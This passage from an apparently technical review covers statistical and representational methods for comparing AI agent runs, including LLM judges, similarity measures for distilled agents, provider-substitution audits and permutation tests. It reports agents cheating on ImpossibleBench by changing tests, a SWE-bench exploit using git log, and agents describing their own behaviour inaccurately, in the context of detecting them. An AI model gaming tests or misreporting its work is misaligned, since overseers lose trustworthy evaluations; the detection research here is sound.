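Real data show a similar split. Oderinwale's action patterns identified agents well and placed a distilled student close to its teacher. But resemblance to the teacher was a weak predictor of whether the student would succeed. The student's passing runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failing runs shared 19.3%.

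Identification can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, such as a switch to a different command for the same action.

### Predicting success from the most similar run

Oderinwale tested several representations by predicting that each run would have the same outcome as the run most similar to it. The score is F1, which Dubois and colleagues also used for their refusal scanner.

| Basis for comparing runs | F1 |
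|---|---|
| Structural patterns | 0.347 |
| Distance between action sequences | 0.274 |
| Overlap in edit actions | 0.256 |
| Narrative description | 0.177 |
| The agent's plan | 0.155 |
| Judgements by four language models | 0.000–0.363 |
| Another run chosen at random | 0.13–0.24 |

The three representations taken directly from the recorded actions beat the random range, and the two written accounts fall inside it. This suggests that the actions contain information about success that the accounts lack.

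The differences among the action-based methods are less certain. The test used 289 runs, the same number as for Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, which solved 69 of its tasks. A method that predicted 69 successes would need about 24 correct predictions to score 0.347 and about 19 to score 0.274. The top two action-based methods would then differ by about five runs, and chance could easily produce that gap.

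None of the methods predicts success well, either. If these are the Claude 3.5 runs and F1 refers to successes, as the random range suggests, then predicting success for every run would score 0.39, higher than anything in the table.

The written accounts may have scored poorly because they were inaccurate. Oderinwale compared the precision of agents' descriptions of their own behaviour with that of shuffled descriptions. For Claude 3, precision was 0.833, against 0.678 after shuffling. For Claude 4, it was 0.500, against 0.536 after shuffling, so the model's descriptions matched its runs no better than shuffled ones did. This is evidence against relying on what agents say about themselves, but it applies less to descriptions that another model writes from the recorded action and its result.

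### How well do language-model judges agree?

GPT-4o had the highest score in the table, 0.363, but its prompt included the correct fix for each bug, which the structural patterns did not use. Analysts rarely have the correct fixes in a real deployment.

The judges looked for the first step where a plan departed from the correct fix and classified the error. In a "surface" error, the plan names the wrong file or function. In a "compositional" error, it has the right location but the wrong operation or order, and in a "relational" error, it gets a dependency wrong. The judges could also answer that there was no departure.

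| Judge | Responses judged | Called compositional | Mean kappa with the other judges | F1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 286 | 38.1% | 0.136 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4o mini | 285 | 36.5% | 0.156 | 0.246 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87 | 17.2% | 0.128 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 21.8% | 0.123 | 0.000 |

Kappa between judges from different model families was below 0.05, almost no agreement beyond chance. The two GPT models agreed with each other more, as did the two open-weight models. A company that labelled one month's runs with GPT-4o and the next month's with Qwen might therefore see compositional errors halve even if its agent hadn't changed. Part of the gap in the table could come from the samples, since the open-weight models judged fewer than a third as many responses.

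All four judges date from 2024, and the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested agreed with one another much more. The question was also unusually difficult because a single mistake can involve both a wrong operation and a wrong dependency. These results are a reason to check agreement for each new set of categories, but they don't show that language models disagree this much about clear behaviours such as refusals.

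### A search test with a built-in answer

Exact rules did far better than language models in Oderinwale's search test, but the test's design guaranteed that result. Each query described a pattern of actions, such as reading a certain number of files, taking one action after another, or never taking a particular action. ProcGrep, which uses exact rules, scored an F1 of 1.000. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.278. The much older GPT-4o mini scored 0.221, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.152.

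The correct answers in this test were whatever ProcGrep's own structural match returned, so its perfect score is not evidence of accuracy. The language models may have scored low because they miscounted actions or lost track of the order in long runs, but also because they recognised actions that the sorting rules missed. If an agent ran its tests through a shell command that the rules didn't cover, a model that correctly identified the tests would lose points.

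ProcGrep was also much faster than the language models, regardless of which method was right. It took about a millionth of a second per decision, while the language models took between 0.66 and 1.73 seconds. This is another reason to use exact rules wherever the event categories are reliable.

### Estimating a solve rate from a few tasks

Predicting the solve rate of a whole benchmark is easier than predicting the outcome of each run, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* tests whether embeddings can help a developer who has changed an agent estimate its new solve rate without rerunning every task.

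The method groups the tasks by how often earlier runs solved them. It then picks the tasks in each group whose earlier trajectories lie closest to the group's average embedding. The new version attempts only those tasks. Running 10% of the tasks saves about 90% of the tokens on average.

The researchers tested the method on runs of one harness with different models and on runs of five harnesses. They drew 1,000 sets of 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chose tasks using earlier runs, and compared the estimated solve rates with the actual rates in later runs. The table gives the typical error in percentage points when the agent attempts 10% of the tasks.

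| How the tasks were chosen | Same harness, different models | Different harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| At random within groups with the same past results | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Closest to the average embedding of each group | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Past results account for most of the improvement. Embeddings lowered the average error by a further 11.4% when the model changed and 3.1% when the harness changed. With 30% of the tasks, they lowered it by 7.0% when the model changed but raised it by 3.2% when the harness changed. The 1,000 sets overlap heavily because they all come from the same 500 tasks, so their results are not independent.

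The benefit is clearer for avoiding an unlucky choice of tasks. When the model changed, the worst-case error was 15.9 percentage points for an unlucky random draw within the groups (the 95th percentile) and 8.6 points for the embedding method, which always makes the same choice from the same history.

With each of five selection rules, pooled embeddings performed as well as or better than the full sequence of step embeddings. Order may still matter for comparing agents, because the pooled vectors included the first, middle and last steps and so kept some information about order. The solve rate can also be estimated accurately without the order of the agent's actions if past results and the typical content of the steps already show how difficult a task is.

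The choice of tasks also depends on the goal. One selection rule picked tasks whose trajectories were as different from one another as possible. At 10%, its average error was 1.4% to 3.1% larger than a random draw's within the groups. Typical tasks are better for estimating a solve rate, but a reviewer looking for rare misbehaviour would probably want the unusual ones.

### Finding a problem that is already known

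*Hodoscope* uses a measure that suits such a reviewer, the number of actions someone would have to read, in the order the program suggests, before reaching one that shows a known problem. An action counted as showing the problem only if it matched a strict text rule, for example by using `git log` to look through the project's history. The paper also reports tests that removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

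| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outlier detection with HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Each number is the average position of the first confirmed problem over ten repeats, and lower is better. On SWE-bench, embedding the raw text instead of the summaries moved that average from 3 to 31, no better than random order. But the method still worked fairly well without summaries on the other two data sets, so the value of summaries depends on the data.

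How common a problem is also affects these results. If a share $p$ of the actions match the rule, a reviewer reading in random order has to read about $1/p$ actions to find the first match. The rule matched 17.3% of the examined actions on Commit0, 3.3% on SWE-bench and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench, so the reviewer would have to read about 6, 30 and 89 actions respectively. Improving on random order is therefore much easier on ImpossibleBench than on Commit0.

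Comparing groups hardly mattered on Commit0 or SWE-bench but made a large difference on ImpossibleBench. Without the comparison, the average position on ImpossibleBench was 62, with a standard deviation of 72, so the problem appeared early in some repeats and very late in others. Testing on only one of these benchmarks could have led to the wrong conclusion about which parts are necessary.

The HDBSCAN row shows that results also depend on the method applied to the representation. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm, used here to rank actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters of the other groups. It received the same two-dimensional map as *Hodoscope*, and the developers chose its main setting using the correct answers, yet on SWE-bench the first problem appeared at position 87 in its ranking. The map contained the information, but the algorithm treated isolated unusual actions much like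 a concentrated new behavior.

This standard is limited to problems that someone has already found. *Hodoscope* itself found the flaw in Commit0, so the other two data sets are a fairer test of it. The ranking measures how useful a method is before anyone knows what the problem is. Once someone knows that `git log` is the problem, a text search finds every instance immediately.

### What happens when a judge knows what to look for?

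Claude Opus 4.6 classified the SWE-bench problem as routine until the developers described the exploit. They tested this on only one trajectory, so the result shows that a judge can miss a problem but not how often that happens.

A larger experiment on ImpossibleBench tested whether examples would help language models detect cheating. Four models scored complete runs for signs of cheating, using two versions of the prompt. Both versions included instructions to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests was never acceptable. The second also included six examples of cheating found with *Hodoscope*.

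The developers measured the results with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a cheating run higher than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the weaker judges and hurt the strongest one. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. The developers suggest that the examples may have narrowed its search to particular forms of cheating, although the list was described as incomplete in the prompt. They tested only one set of examples, so a different set might have worked better. An analyst who adds examples after discovering a problem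 should check that the labeller still detects other forms of it.

### Looking for a teacher's habits

A deliberate change is a more direct test, because the researchers know what they altered. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in *When Agents Look the Same* to evaluate measures of similarity between agents. They wanted to know whether some models had picked up habits by training on other models' runs.

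Two agents that solve the same task will share some actions simply because the task requires them. To cancel a flight, every successful agent has to call `cancel_reservation`, but only some check the booking first with `get_reservation_details`. Yang and colleagues call a tool mandatory for a task if every model that succeeds uses it, and optional if only some do. Their measure, Action Graph Similarity, averages three parts:

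- *Optional tools*: the share of optional tools that both agents use or both leave out.
- *Sequence habits*: how similar the agents are in reading data just before or after changing it, and in retrying a tool after an error.
- *Dependencies*: how similar they are in reusing earlier results, in the length of their longest chain of dependent calls, and in using one result for several later calls.

Separating mandatory from optional tools makes differences between agents easier to see. On optional tools alone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 87.5%. Counting all tools raised Gemini's score to 82.5% and left Opus's unchanged, which shrank the gap from 20.8 to 5.0 percentage points. A histogram of all calls probably hides differences in the same way, because actions that the task requires make different agents look alike.

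Among the models from other companies, Kimi-K2 in its thinking mode was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 82.7%. Kimi may have learned from Claude, but similarity alone can't establish that. All eight models in another comparison were more similar to Claude than to GPT-5. The difference was 5.8 percentage points for Kimi and 7.7 for DeepSeek R1, which came out months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can't have learned from it. R1 might have learned from an earlier Claude model, or Claude's habits may be more common than GPT-5's.

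The harness can also make different models' runs more similar. On 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 21% of optional tools in a basic harness and 76% in OpenHands, whose prompt includes instructions such as to combine several actions.

### Recovering a planted change

To test the measure on a known case, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, which played no part in the training. A good measure of inherited habits should show a much larger increase in similarity to Claude than to R1.

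They compared their measure with one based on graph edit distance. If $d$ is the cost of the changes needed to turn one graph into another, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d}{|V_1| + |V_2| + |E_1| + |E_2|},$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of nodes and edges in each graph. They also had a language model rate how similar the agents' wording was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Toward Claude (teacher) | Toward R1 (unrelated) |
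|---|---|---|
| Action Graph Similarity | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Sequence habits | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Dependencies | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |
| Wording | 2.03 → 3.39 | 2.00 → 2.81 |

The student's Action Graph Similarity to its teacher, Claude, rose by 0.13, while its similarity to R1 fell by 0.05. Similarity based on graph edit distance rose by almost the same amount for both, 0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for R1. A likely reason is that the student got better at the tasks and so took more of the steps that any capable agent takes. An analyst who used only graph edit distance, and compared the student only with Claude, could have mistaken this general improvement for imitation.

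The overall result is less clear than it looks, because two thirds of the rise toward Claude came from the dependency part, which also rose considerably toward R1. This part compares each agent's three dependency features by the angle between their vectors. Two of the features are shares between 0 and 1, but the third is the length of a chain, which can be much larger and so dominate the score. Suppose one agent reuses earlier results in 50% of its calls, has a longest chain of 3, and uses 20% of its results more than once. Another has values of 90%, 5 and 60%. Their vectors are $(0.5, 3, 0.2)$ and $(0.9, 5, 0.6)$, and their similarity is 0.999, although the agents behave quite differently. If one agent has no dependencies, the method sets the score to zero. The student's rise may therefore mostly show that it learned to chain calls, as any competent agent would.

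The 0.05 drop in the student's score against R1 is also about as large as the variation from changing a model's sampling temperature, which was 0.053 for Kimi-K2 and 0.038 for DeepSeek V3. The component scores are more convincing, because the optional-tool score fell by 0.17 and the sequence score by 0.14, while temperature changed them by at most 0.045 and 0.025. But the student may vary more than those two models, and the experiment had only one student and one teacher. Training a second student on R1's runs would test whether the pattern reverses, as it should if the measure detects inherited habits.

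Which parts of the measure distinguish agents also depends on whether the runs succeeded. In a pairwise comparison of Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on tasks that both agents had solved, all three pairs had sequence scores between 0.89 and 0.91. The optional-tool score was 0.66 for Kimi and Claude but less than 0.20 for the other two pairs. On tasks that both agents had failed, the sequence scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, perhaps because the agents recovered from errors in different ways.

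Training on another model's runs changes many habits at once, so this experiment can't show whether a measure would detect a change in order alone, or a new habit that appears in half of the runs. A stricter test would make one such change at a time in real runs, as the running example does in invented runs, and apply every representation to the same logs.

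## When is a difference between two populations of runs statistically real?

Two samples of runs from the same agent always differ a little, so a gap between two versions is evidence of a change only if chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The p-value estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large, and analysts conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation depends on the number of independent observations, and agent logs contain far fewer of these than you would expect from their length.

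### Steps from the same run

Suppose an analyst has 100 runs of 40 steps each and records whether each of the 4,000 steps was a test. Some runs involve a lot of testing and others very little, so steps in the same run tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity as the share of total variance that comes from differences between runs.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single step, $N$ the number of runs and $m$ the number of steps per run. The variance of the overall average is

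$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent steps would give only the fraction in front. The bracket appears because each step has $m-1$ companions in its run, and each of them adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing the number of steps by the bracket gives the number of independent steps that would be equally informative. With $\rho = 0.2$, it is

$$\frac{4{,}000}{1+39\times 0.2} = \frac{4{,}000}{8.8} \approx 455.$$

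Longer runs barely help. If each run had 400 steps, the 40,000 steps would be equivalent to about 495 independent ones, and no run length could raise that number above $N/\rho = 500$. Doubling the number of 40-step runs would give the equivalent of 909 independent steps.

Ignoring this correlation can lead us to mistake chance variation for a real difference. Suppose version A uses 600 of its 4,000 calls for tests and version B uses 700 of its 4,000. If the calls were independent, the p-value would be about 0.002. With the correlation above, the standard error is $\sqrt{8.8} \approx 3$ times as large and the p-value is about 0.31.

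The simplest remedy is to compute one value per run, such as its share of tests, and compare 100 values with 100 values. An analyst who wants to keep the step-level data can use the clustered standard error from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If $s_{i,c}$ is the value of item $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and $n$ is the number of items, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \Bigl(\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

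The added products are mostly positive when items in a cluster deviate from the average in the same direction. The paper's clusters are groups of related test questions, but the formula also applies to steps grouped by run. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, gets a similar result by resampling whole clusters. Neither method is safe to use automatically when there are few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal distribution can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when the data are clustered.

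### Runs of the same task

Runs of the same task also resemble one another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran two models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The intraclass correlation of answer correctness ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. The correlation for a habit such as testing could be higher or lower. Even at 0.304, a thousand runs, with 100 on each of ten tasks, would give as much information about tasks in general as 32 runs on separate tasks.

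It is therefore usually better to add tasks than to repeat them. With $n$ tasks and $T$ runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one task. For a fixed total of $nT$ runs, only the first term depends on how the analyst divides them. If $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

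When both versions attempt the same tasks, comparing them within each task can remove much of the variation between tasks. This is called a paired design. Here are the numbers of tests in one run of each version on six invented tasks.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Version B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

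The average difference is 1.33. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error as $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d)/n}$, where $d$ is the difference on a task. Here that error is 0.21. Treating the twelve runs as two unrelated groups would give a standard error of 1.85, because most of the variation is between tasks.

### The permutation test

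With only six tasks, a formula based on the normal distribution is hard to justify. A permutation test avoids it by using the data to find out what chance would produce:

1. Choose a measure of the difference between the versions and compute it. Here it is the average difference, 1.33.
2. In each task, either leave the labels A and B as they are or swap them. If the versions behave alike, each arrangement was equally likely.
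3. Compute the measure again with the new labels.
4. Repeat this for every possible arrangement, or for several thousand random ones.
5. Find the share of arrangements that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. This share is the p-value.

With six tasks, there are $2^6 = 64$ arrangements. Only the original and the one that swaps every pair give a difference of at least 1.33 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. Shuffling the labels across all twelve runs, ignoring task, would give a p-value of about 0.5.

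If each version has several runs per task, the analyst shuffles the version labels among that task's runs and keeps the number per version fixed. Each run must stay whole, since shuffling individual steps would treat them as independent again. This tests whether the agents differ on these particular tasks, so a large change on one task out of fifty could be enough for significance. To test whether the agents differ on tasks in general, the analyst can swap all of A's runs on a task with all of B's, so that each task counts as one observation.

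The measure in step 1 can be almost anything, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two histograms, the average alignment cost against a process model, or the difference in how often a behaviour label occurs. Permutation tests therefore work with every representation described so far. The measure determines which changes the test is likely to detect.

### Category counts and short feature vectors

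The usual measure for category counts is the chi-squared statistic. For each category and version, it takes the difference between the observed count and the count expected if the versions were the same, squares it, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The standard thresholds assume independent calls, so for agent runs the analyst should compute the statistic from the calls but find its p-value by shuffling whole runs between versions.

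When each run is a short vector of features, Hotelling's $T^2$ compares the two average vectors. Let $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ be the averages over $n_A$ and $n_B$ runs, and $S$ the pooled covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Then

$$T^2 = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,(\bar f_A-\bar f_B)^\top S^{-1}(\bar f_A-\bar f_B).$$

With one feature, $T^2$ is the square of the ordinary $t$ statistic. With several, the covariance matrix gives more weight to unusual combinations of features. Suppose each version has 100 runs, and edits and tests have a correlation of 0.8, so runs with many edits usually have many tests. If version B averages half a standard deviation more of both, $T^2$ is about 14. If it averages half a standard deviation more edits but half a standard deviation fewer tests, $T^2$ is 125. The 5% threshold is about 6 in both cases.

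Hotelling's test detects only differences in averages. In the mixture change, the average number of tests per run stays at one, so Hotelling's test on that feature doesn't detect the change. Adding a feature for whether the run contains any test would reveal it. The features also can't be redundant. If a vector contains every share of a histogram, the last share follows from the others and $S$ has no inverse, so the analyst has to drop one share.

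### AgentAssay's fingerprints

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Hotelling's test to check whether an agent has changed after an update. The method turns each run into a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers covering the shares of different tools and actions, the run's length and structure, the length and complexity of the output, errors and recoveries, and cost. It then reduces the fingerprints to the directions that account for 95% of their variance and applies the test to the reduced fingerprints.

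That reduction can discard the change, because a new habit that appears in a few runs adds little variance and may fall in the remaining 5%. A feature with large values, such as the number of output tokens, can also dominate the variance unless the analyst first puts the features on a common scale.

The threshold for $T^2$ is a standard result for normally distributed features, and is only approximate for skewed ones such as cost. Bhardwaj also gives a theorem on how many fewer runs the fingerprint test needs than a pass-rate test, and concludes from it that fingerprints are strictly better at finding behavioural changes. A pass-rate test can't find a change that leaves the pass rate the same, but when the pass rate is the main thing that changes, the other features can add noise and make the fingerprint test less sensitive.

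Bhardwaj's experiments used four real language models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks. Testing fingerprints from about 20 runs had a reported detection power of 0.86, while pass-rate tests had a power of 0 because every run passed. Power is the chance of detecting a real change, but Bhardwaj describes experiments with deliberately introduced regressions as still in preparation. Without a known change, we can't tell whether the fingerprint test was right. If the compared runs came from an unchanged agent, 0.86 would be the false alarm rate. The paper reports no false alarm rate for unchanged agents, and elsewhere it gives the power as 0.79 and 0.80. The runs were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens in the paper's survey of the models, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work for hundreds of steps.

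### Maximum mean discrepancy

Histograms and short vectors are easy to average, but graphs and sequences are not. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs only a kernel: a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two runs are. For two populations $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent runs from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent runs from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity within each population, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the populations are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

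For embeddings, a common kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A similarity score is a valid kernel only if it behaves like an inner product between vectors, and scores based on dynamic time warping can fail this condition.

The simplest kernel is 1 when two observations match and 0 otherwise. If $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the frequencies of category $a$ in the two populations, two observations from $P$ match with probability $\sum_a p(a)^2$, and one from each population match with probability $\sum_a p(a)q(a)$. The formula becomes

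$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_a p(a)^2 + \sum_a q(a)^2 - 2\sum_a p(a)q(a) = \sum_a \bigl(p(a)-q(a)\bigr)^2,$$

the squared distance between the two frequency vectors. Applied to the number of tests per run, this gives 1.5 for the baseline and the mixture change, although their averages are equal. Applied to complete variants, it would be of little use for most real agents, because two runs almost never match.

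With a characteristic kernel, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The matching kernel is characteristic when the number of categories is finite, so with enough data, a test that uses it can detect any difference in the category frequencies. But the test compares only the distributions of the representation, $P_f$ and $Q_f$, so it can't detect a difference that the representation removed, such as the argument change, for which the MMD between variants is exactly 0.

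### AgentProv's test of tool choices

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the matching kernel to check whether a company selling access to a language model is serving the model it advertises. They give the model a request and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three differently named calendar tools, and record which one it calls. The standard test uses 20 such situations, called templates, and records 50 choices in each. They compare how often the model chooses each tool with the frequencies from a trusted copy, and find the p-value by shuffling the two sources' labels within each template 1,000 times.

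The shuffling controls false alarms as long as the choices within a template are independent, which is a reasonable assumption here because each choice comes from a separate request. The calls in a long agent run can't reasonably be assumed independent, so the same procedure would have to shuffle whole runs.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. However, different models are easier to tell apart than two versions of one agent, and the test compared single tool choices, which are much simpler than runs.

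Wang and colleagues also measured what happens when a provider serves the advertised model for only some requests. In theory, if half the requests go to the genuine model, the difference between the frequency vectors is halved and the squared distance falls to a quarter. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o, the measured squared distance was $6.7\times10^{-5}$ with full substitution and $2.5\times10^{-5}$ with half. The genuine model compared with itself gave $0.75\times10^{-5}$, and after subtracting this baseline from both values, the drop is close to the predicted one. The test detected full substitution but not half. An agent update that changes behaviour in only some runs would be harder to detect for the same reason.

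The loss of information in tool choices was useful for this audit because providers often add hidden instructions to a request, which change a genuine model's wording. In 15 trials with five small models and three added instructions, the tool-choice test wrongly rejected the genuine model once, while two text-based tests did so 10 and 8 times. An analyst looking for changes in wording would need one of the text-based tests.

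### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

Another approach is to train a classifier on some of the runs to predict which version produced each run, then test it on the rest. If the versions behave alike, the classifier can do no better than guessing. Suppose the held-out set has 100 runs of each version and the classifier labels 116 of the 200 correctly. Guessing would get at least that many right only about 1% of the time, so the result is evidence of a difference.

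The classifier can use any representation, including raw text, and learns useful combinations of features by itself. But training it leaves fewer runs for the test, and an accuracy near 50% may mean only that the classifier was weak or had too little training data. The analyst should keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split and compute the p-value by shuffling labels within tasks. Otherwise, similar runs would count as independent evidence.

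*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that shows what the difference is as well as whether there is one. A language model reads 20 pairs of responses from the original and altered models and describes how they differ. A second language model receives the description and a new response, and scores from 0 to 100 which of the two models the response resembles. The description passes if the scores for the two models' responses differ by more than chance.

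Pope and colleagues tested this by instructing a model to adopt 36 different personas, and the method recovered each persona in all four repetitions. They also compared models before and after real modifications. With one set of prompts, an average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed for a model trained on another model's reasoning, while none passed for a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The method therefore doesn't seem to produce false differences when there are few real ones, though this evidence, too, comes from single responses instead of agent runs.

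### Testing 400 bigrams at once

Twenty event types form 400 possible bigrams. If the two populations do not differ and an analyst tests each bigram at the 5% level, about $400 \times 0.05 = 20$ will still appear significant.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/400 = 0.000125$. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold slightly after each finding.

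The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position $j$ at which

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q,$$

and reports everything up to that position. With $m = 400$ and $q = 0.05$, the threshold grows by 0.000125 at each position.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
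|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 |
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.000125 | 0.000250 |
| 3 | 0.00030 | 0.000125 | 0.000375 |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000125 | 0.000500 |
| 5 | 0.00060 | 0.000125 | 0.000625 |
| 6 | 0.00200 | 0.000125 | 0.000750 |

If all later p-values are also above their thresholds, Benjamini–Hochberg reports five changes and Bonferroni two. Bigrams are not independent, since a new edit adds two of them, one with the step before it and one with the step after. The basic Benjamini–Hochberg method remains valid under only some kinds of dependence. Alternatively, one can repeatedly shuffle the version labels and record the largest standardised difference among all 400 bigrams each time. An observed standardised difference that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant after correcting for all 400 tests.

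All these corrections must include every test the analyst ran. *evalci* applies them to all pairwise comparisons so that users can't correct only for the ones they report. With 1,000 random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too large to pass the Bonferroni threshold in the table. Passing that threshold requires at least 7,999 shuffles.

A single global test on the complete bigram table avoids the problem of multiple comparisons, but it doesn't identify which bigrams changed. Which approach is more sensitive depends on how widespread the change is. Take ten independent features and a target of an 80% chance of detecting some change:

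- If only one feature has changed, testing all ten separately with a Bonferroni correction takes about 1.7 times as many runs as testing that feature alone, and a global test takes about 2.1 times as many.
- If all ten have changed by the same small amount, the global test needs only about half as many runs as the separate tests.

A sensible compromise is to plan a few specific tests for changes the developer cares about and add one global test for everything else. If the global test is significant, the analyst can then look for the source of the difference. AgentProv's statistic, for instance, is a sum with one term per template, so the largest terms show where the models differ most. Wang and colleagues treat this breakdown as descriptive, and a specific claim based on it needs new data.

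### Comparing a version with its own rerun

A direct way to measure ordinary variation is to collect two batches of runs from the old version, A, each as large as the batch planned for the new version, B. If the two A batches differ by 0.02 on some measure, a gap of 0.03 between A and B is weak evidence of a real difference. One pair of batches gives only one measurement of ordinary variation, so it is better to repeat the comparison. Badertdinov and Golubev did this by splitting each agent's runs into random halves.

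Random halves and permutation tests both assume that runs within a batch are independent. If all of B's runs took place on a day when a search service was slow, they may differ from A's for reasons unrelated to the version. Rerunning A on another day can show how large such differences are. Interleaving the two versions' runs is better still, because both then run under the same conditions.

Comparing reruns of the same version also checks the test itself. At the 5% level, about one in twenty of these comparisons should be significant. Wang and colleagues made 36 with their standard settings and had no false alarms, which is reassuring but consistent with a true rate of up to 8%. Across a grid of 24 sample sizes, they had one false alarm in 864 comparisons, where a 5% rate would give about 43. The comparisons may have reused the same data, but the test still seems stricter than intended,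 possibly because a fixed random seed determined the order in which the tools appeared. If both samples had the same orders, they would be more alike than samples formed by random shuffling, and the test would be less sensitive than it could be.

A test can also give false alarms more often than its nominal rate. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) introduces a permutation test for whether an agent's answers have changed over time. In simulations with a nominal rate of 5%, the test gave false alarms in 5–10% of cases. Using separate parts of the data for separate stages of the analysis corrected the rate but made the test somewhat less sensitive.

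They then applied the uncorrected test to 99 agents that imitate members of the US Congress by using their past tweets to answer questions. The agents' answers changed significantly over time on public health, politics and even sweets, so significance alone was not informative. The sweets questions served as a control. Changes in the public-health answers were larger close to the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic (p = 0.014), while the sweets answers showed no such pattern (p = 0.96). The result for politics fell in between (p = 0.11). A developer can likewise include tasks that an update should not affect as controls.

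*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses an intraclass correlation to compare score differences with ordinary variation. The groups are agent configurations attempting the same task, so a high value means that scores differ more between configurations than between repeated runs. This coefficient is not comparable to the one from GAIA, where the groups are tasks.

### Small changes in large samples

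With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose two versions have 100,000 independent runs each, and 50.0% of one version's runs and 50.7% of the other's contain a test after the last edit. The p-value would be about 0.002. The change is probably real, but few developers would act on it. A confidence interval for the difference, here about 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, is more useful than the p-value because it shows how large the change could be.

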